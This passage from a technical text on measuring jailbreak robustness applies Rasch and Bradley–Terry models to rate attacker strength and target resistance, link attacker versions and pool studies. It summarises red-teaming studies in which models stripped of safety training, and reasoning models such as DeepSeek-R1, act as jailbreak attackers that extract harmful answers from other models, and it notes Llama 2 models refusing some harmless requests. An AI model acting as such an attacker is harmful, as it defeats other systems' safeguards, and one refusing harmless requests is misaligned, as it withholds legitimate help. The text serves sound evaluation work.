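Exam boards face a similar problem with three factors instead of two, because a mark depends on the candidate, the task and the marker. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, added a term for the marker's severity to the Rasch model, which is the response model with *a* = 1 for every question. They applied this *many-facet Rasch model* to an exam in which 15 markers rated 287 laboratory technicians. Three markers rated each candidate, in combinations that varied enough to connect all 15. The strictest marker was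 0.86 units more severe than the most lenient. After correction for severity, a candidate with 25 points out of 45 was level with one who had 33. With a pass mark of 30, only the second would have passed on raw scores.

McGrane, in *Rasch analysis of comparative judgements*, describes the Bradley–Terry model as the conditional form of the Rasch model. For attacks, this has a useful consequence. Suppose an attacker tries the same goal on targets A and B and breaks exactly one of them. The odds that it broke A are

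e^(*s* − *r*_A) / e^(*s* − *r*_B) = e^(*r*_B − *r*_A)

If model A is one unit less resistant than model B and an attacker breaks exactly one of them, that model is A 73% of the time. This holds whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, because the attacker's strength cancels out of the comparison.

### Predicting strength from a capability test

A new attacker has no results yet, so evaluators would like to predict its strength from something they can measure beforehand. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested whether general capability is enough. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would not refuse to attack, then tested them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairs. The attackers used up to four published methods, including the iterative attack PAIR, with about 25 attempts at each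 of 50 HarmBench requests. For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the *capability gap* as

*δ* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A gap of one unit is the difference between scoring 73% and 50%. For each target, they fitted a straight line, and the median line was

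logit(success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

On this line, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. An attacker one unit more capable than its target succeeds on 72%, and one that is one unit less capable succeeds on 7%. In Bradley–Terry terms, the attacker's strength is 1.73 times the logit of its score, and the target's resistance is 1.73 times the logit of its own score, plus 0.79.

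The capability gap explained between 41% and 81% of the variance in the logit of the success rate, depending on the target. Four early Llama models were far more resistant than their capability predicted and were excluded from the median line. For Llama 2 7B, the fitted line predicts a 1.6% success rate for an equally capable attacker, 3.4 units below the median on the logit scale. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this resistance to unusually intensive safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama releases followed the general trend.

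The evidence is weaker for the most capable targets. The closed models all scored higher than any attacker, and the researchers attacked them with only one or two of the four methods to save money. Taking the best of fewer methods gives a lower success rate, so part of the steep fall in success against capable targets may come from the test design. AISI found only a weak link between capability and robustness when the attackers were human.

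Panfilov and colleagues also used the median line to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective. They fixed the human MMLU-Pro score at 89.8%, at which the line implies success on 31% of requests against a target with the same score and 11% against one that scores 95%. But human attackers improve and use new tools, as AISI's experts have done.

A later test shows that a model's general capability can also be a poor predictor of its strength as an attacker. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models attack nine targets in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 got an answer graded at the highest level of harm from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, or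 became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. These attackers still had their safety training, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. Stanford AIMS Lab treats ordinary ability and resistance as separate traits whose correlation has to be measured, and the ability to attack should be treated as a separate trait too.

### Linking two versions of an attacker

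Evaluators can measure a new attacker's strength directly by running it on models that the old attacker has already attacked. Suppose an evaluator has run both attackers on two reference models, but only the old attacker on an earlier model and only the new attacker on a new model.

| Target | Old attacker breaks it | New attacker breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 50% | 73% |
| Reference 2 | 27% | 50% |
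| Earlier model | 38% | not tested |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

The logit rises from 0 to 1 on the first reference and from −1 to 0 on the second, so the new attacker is one unit stronger. Setting the old attacker's strength at 0 puts the new attacker's at 1. The new attacker breaks the new model half the time, so the new model's resistance is also 1, and the old attacker would break it about 27% of the time. The old attacker broke the earlier model 38% of the time, so that model's resistance is −ln(0.38/0.62), or 0.49. The new model is therefore about half a unit more resistant than the earlier one, even though its raw break rate is higher (50% versus 38%).

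Game Arena keeps its scale steady in a similar way. It grew from 23 models to 39 during 2026, and Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of the unchanged older models fixed so that adding new models would not shift the scale. Individual ratings can still move. GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 Elo points and GPT-5.6 Sol from 243.3 to 221.8, while Claude Opus 5 barely changed. New opponents or updates to the software around the models could explain the falls.

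Putting two attackers on the same scale requires at least one target that both have attacked. Without one, a higher success rate could reflect a stronger attacker or weaker targets, and the data cannot distinguish the two. The same problem arises when each model is tested on its own generated questions. One shared target is enough to calculate the shift between the two attackers' results but not to check it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a single survey question to link a scale based on human ratings of hate speech to one based on AI ratings. If AI models interpret that question differently from people, the difference shifts every comparison between the two scales.

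Randomly assigning attackers to targets can replace shared targets, as *Rating, Judges and Fairness* suggests for exams in which the markers have no tasks in common. This can work with many human attackers, but not with two versions of one program, because there is only one of each version.

The reference models, including their safeguards, also have to stay the same. Suppose the provider of reference 1 had added a filter between the two tests that raised the model's resistance by 1.2 units. The new attacker would then break it 45% of the time instead of 73%. The average shift would fall from 1 to 0.4, and the new model would wrongly rank below the earlier one. Game Arena treats a model as a new entry when the software that runs it changes, and attack evaluators could do the same when a model's safeguards change.

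Finally, attacks on the references should not succeed almost always or almost never. With 150 independent goals, the standard error of the logit is 0.16 at a success rate of 50% and 0.82 at 1%. If no attempt succeeds, the logit is minus infinity, and any finite value comes from an assumption. Panfilov and colleagues replaced zero successes with half a success. With 50 requests, this gives a rate of 1% and a logit of −4.6. With 500 requests, it would give 0.1% and −6.9, so the estimated shift would change by 2.3 units because of the sample size alone.

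As attackers improve, they will eventually break the old references nearly every time, so evaluators need to add more resistant references before that happens. Each link from old references to new ones adds its own error. If the errors are independent and equally large, four links in a row have twice the standard error of one.

### Checking for interaction

The worked example assumes that the new attacker is one unit stronger against every target. Statisticians call a departure from this an *interaction* between attacker and target. Two attackers and two references are enough for a simple check:

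interaction = (shift on reference 1) − (shift on reference 2)

In the example, this is 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives 4.1 units on HarmBench for the two Qwen3 models, whose ranking depended on the attack.

An estimated interaction near zero is reassuring only if the test could have detected one large enough to matter. The variance of each logit is roughly 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of goals and *p* is the success rate. With 150 goals per pair, the standard error of the interaction is 0.35, so the test would reliably detect only interactions of about one unit or more. The new model leads the earlier one by half a unit, so an undetected interaction could be large enough to reverse their order.

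With more attackers and targets, evaluators can test the whole table for interaction at once. Four attackers and nine targets produce 36 success rates, but the Bradley–Terry model has only 12 free parameters, because one of the 13 ratings sets the zero of the scale, so 24 degrees of freedom remain. The evaluator fits the model, divides the squared difference between each observed and predicted rate by its expected variance, and sums the results. If there is no interaction, the total should be around 24, and it will exceed 36.4 only about 5% of the time. Attempts on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the evaluator has to account for that when calculating the variances.

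The totals that Hagendorff and colleagues report for each attacker and each target are not enough for this test. They count a request as a success if the attacker succeeded against any of the nine targets, so they don't show how each attacker-target pair performed.

Another approach is to add a separate interaction term for every pair and see which terms differ from zero. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine AI raters and ten survey questions, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Even at a 10% threshold, chance would produce only about nine. A large study can also detect interactions too small to matter, so it is more informative to compare their size with the gap between the models the evaluator wants to rank than to test their significance.

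The capability-gap study contains signs that attacker strength and model resistance interact. If a more capable attacker gained equally against every target, all the fitted lines would have the same slope, but the slopes range from 0.92 for o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Some of the lines also cross. An attacker that scores 20% on MMLU-Pro has a predicted success rate of 32% against Qwen2.5 32B and 50% against Vicuna 7B, while one that scores 60% has predicted rates of 97% and 93%. Some of this may be noise, or may occur because replacing extreme values flattens the lines where success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

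When the interaction between attacker and model is large, one resistance score per model is misleading. An evaluator can instead report a separate score for each kind of attack, if the statistical model fits well within each kind. If a decision depends on how a particular model resists a particular attacker, it is better to test that pair directly.

### Carrying the linking error into a ranking

The estimated lead of half a unit in the worked example depends on six success rates: four from the references and one each from the earlier and new models. If every rate comes from 150 independent goals, the two references give the shift with a standard error of 0.17. The two rates for the models being compared contribute a standard error of 0.23. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

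√(0.17² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.29

With linking error included, the 95% interval for the new model's lead is −0.07 to 1.08. The new model is probably more resistant, but the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Ignoring linking error would narrow the interval to 0.05 to 0.96 and make the difference appear significant.

More reference models would reduce this error, but they would not solve the problem of interaction. Suppose the shift between the attackers varies across targets with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the lead then rises to 0.68 with two references and is still 0.58 with ten, because the new model may have an unusual shift that testing other models cannot reveal. If the earlier model is still available, the evaluator could run the new attacker on it instead. With 150 goals, that would give the new model's lead against that attacker without any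 link, with a standard error of about 0.23.

Three models faced both versions of the attacker in Shade, and their shifts between versions had a standard deviation of 2.8 units. The average shift would therefore be a very poor way to estimate how a fourth model would have done against the original version.

Linking errors also make the intervals for individual models hard to compare. Two new models tested with the same attacker share the same linking error, so it cancels when one resistance is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference between models *i* and *j* is

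V_*ij* = C_*ii* + C_*jj* − 2C_*ij*

where C_*ii* and C_*jj* are the variances of the two estimates and C_*ij* is their covariance, which includes the shared error. If the new attacker broke two new models about half the time each, their difference would have a standard error of 0.23. A reader who combined the two published errors as if they were independent would get 0.34. Evaluators should therefore publish the covariances, or the interval for each difference, along with the ratings.

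Plomecka and colleagues use this variance to estimate how confident they can be in the order of two models. They divide the difference by its standard error and look up the result in the normal distribution. In the worked example, this gives 96% confidence that the new model is more resistant if there is no interaction, and 77% if the shift varies by 0.5. They use the figure to decide which games to run next, not as a precise probability. Game Arena schedules fewer games for pairs whose order is already clear, which took 61.7% fewer games than a uniform schedule. Attack evaluators could similarly use most of their budget on models with similar resistance.

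An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty of a full ranking with the *bootstrap*, which means repeatedly resampling the recorded goals with replacement and recalculating everything, including the link. If a model comes third in some samples and seventh in others, the report should give that range. On Game Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol has 201.7 points and two Gemini Flash models have 201.4 each, with intervals of at least 11 points, which are too large to rank the three models.

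The bootstrap has to match the scope of the claim. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, published guidance titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It proposes generalised linear mixed models, a family that includes versions of the response model in which question difficulties are drawn at random from a distribution. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which concerns only the questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, which concerns the wider set of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has wider intervals, and some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalised accuracy.

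NIST's examples use 22 models and three ordinary benchmarks, with no attackers, but the distinction also applies to adversarial evaluations. A result can describe resistance to the five attackers in a study or to attackers like them. To support the second claim, the evaluator has to resample the attackers as well as the goals, because making 1,000 attempts per attacker doesn't increase the number of attackers sampled.

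### When studies can be pooled

Pooling two studies in one statistical model can link targets that were never tested against the same attacker, and can make the ratings more precise. But the studies must measure the same thing, and a difference in the number of attempts is enough to mean they might not.

Suppose *s* − *r* for a single attempt is −4 against one target and −3 against another, which gives success rates of 1.8% and 4.7%. After 25 independent attempts, the rates are 36% and 70%, and the gap between their logits has grown from 1 to 1.4. For targets at −3 and −2, the gap grows from 1 to 2.3. The single-attempt and 25-attempt logit scales therefore differ by more than a constant, even if every goal is equally hard. Studies with different attempt budgets can be pooled if they recorded individual attempts, but usually not if they published only final success rates.

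Using different judges causes a similar problem. A severity term, like the one for exam markers, shifts every logit by the same amount, but the shift from a judge's false positives depends on the true rate. A judge that reports a true rate of 1% as 5.9% raises the logit by 1.8, but the same judge may report a true rate of 50% as 47.5%, which lowers the logit by 0.1. Before fitting the model, evaluators should rescore the saved responses with one judge or correct the rates separately for each target and type of attack.

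The two studies of AI attackers both tested Llama 3.1 70B and o4-mini, so their results look connected, but the test conditions differed. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target a system prompt that emphasised safety, while Hagendorff and colleagues told the targets only to be helpful assistants. The goals, judges and attempt limits also differed. According to the line fitted by Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 62% would reach about 85% of the goals against Llama 3.1 70B. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, four attackers together reached only 33%, partly because the researchers counted only answers detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their success rate with those of other studies because definitions of a jailbreak vary.

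If one study's goals are easier by the same amount for every target, the rating model can fit this as greater strength in that study's attackers. Targets can still be compared across studies, but attackers cannot. If the goals are easier only for some targets, the pooled ratings will be wrong.

Pooling results from two studies is reasonable if the gap in resistance between two shared targets is the same in both, within the margin of error. If the order of the targets reverses, the studies probably measured different kinds of resistance. A study that shares only one target with the rest cannot be checked this way, so its results should stay separate until someone tests a second shared target.
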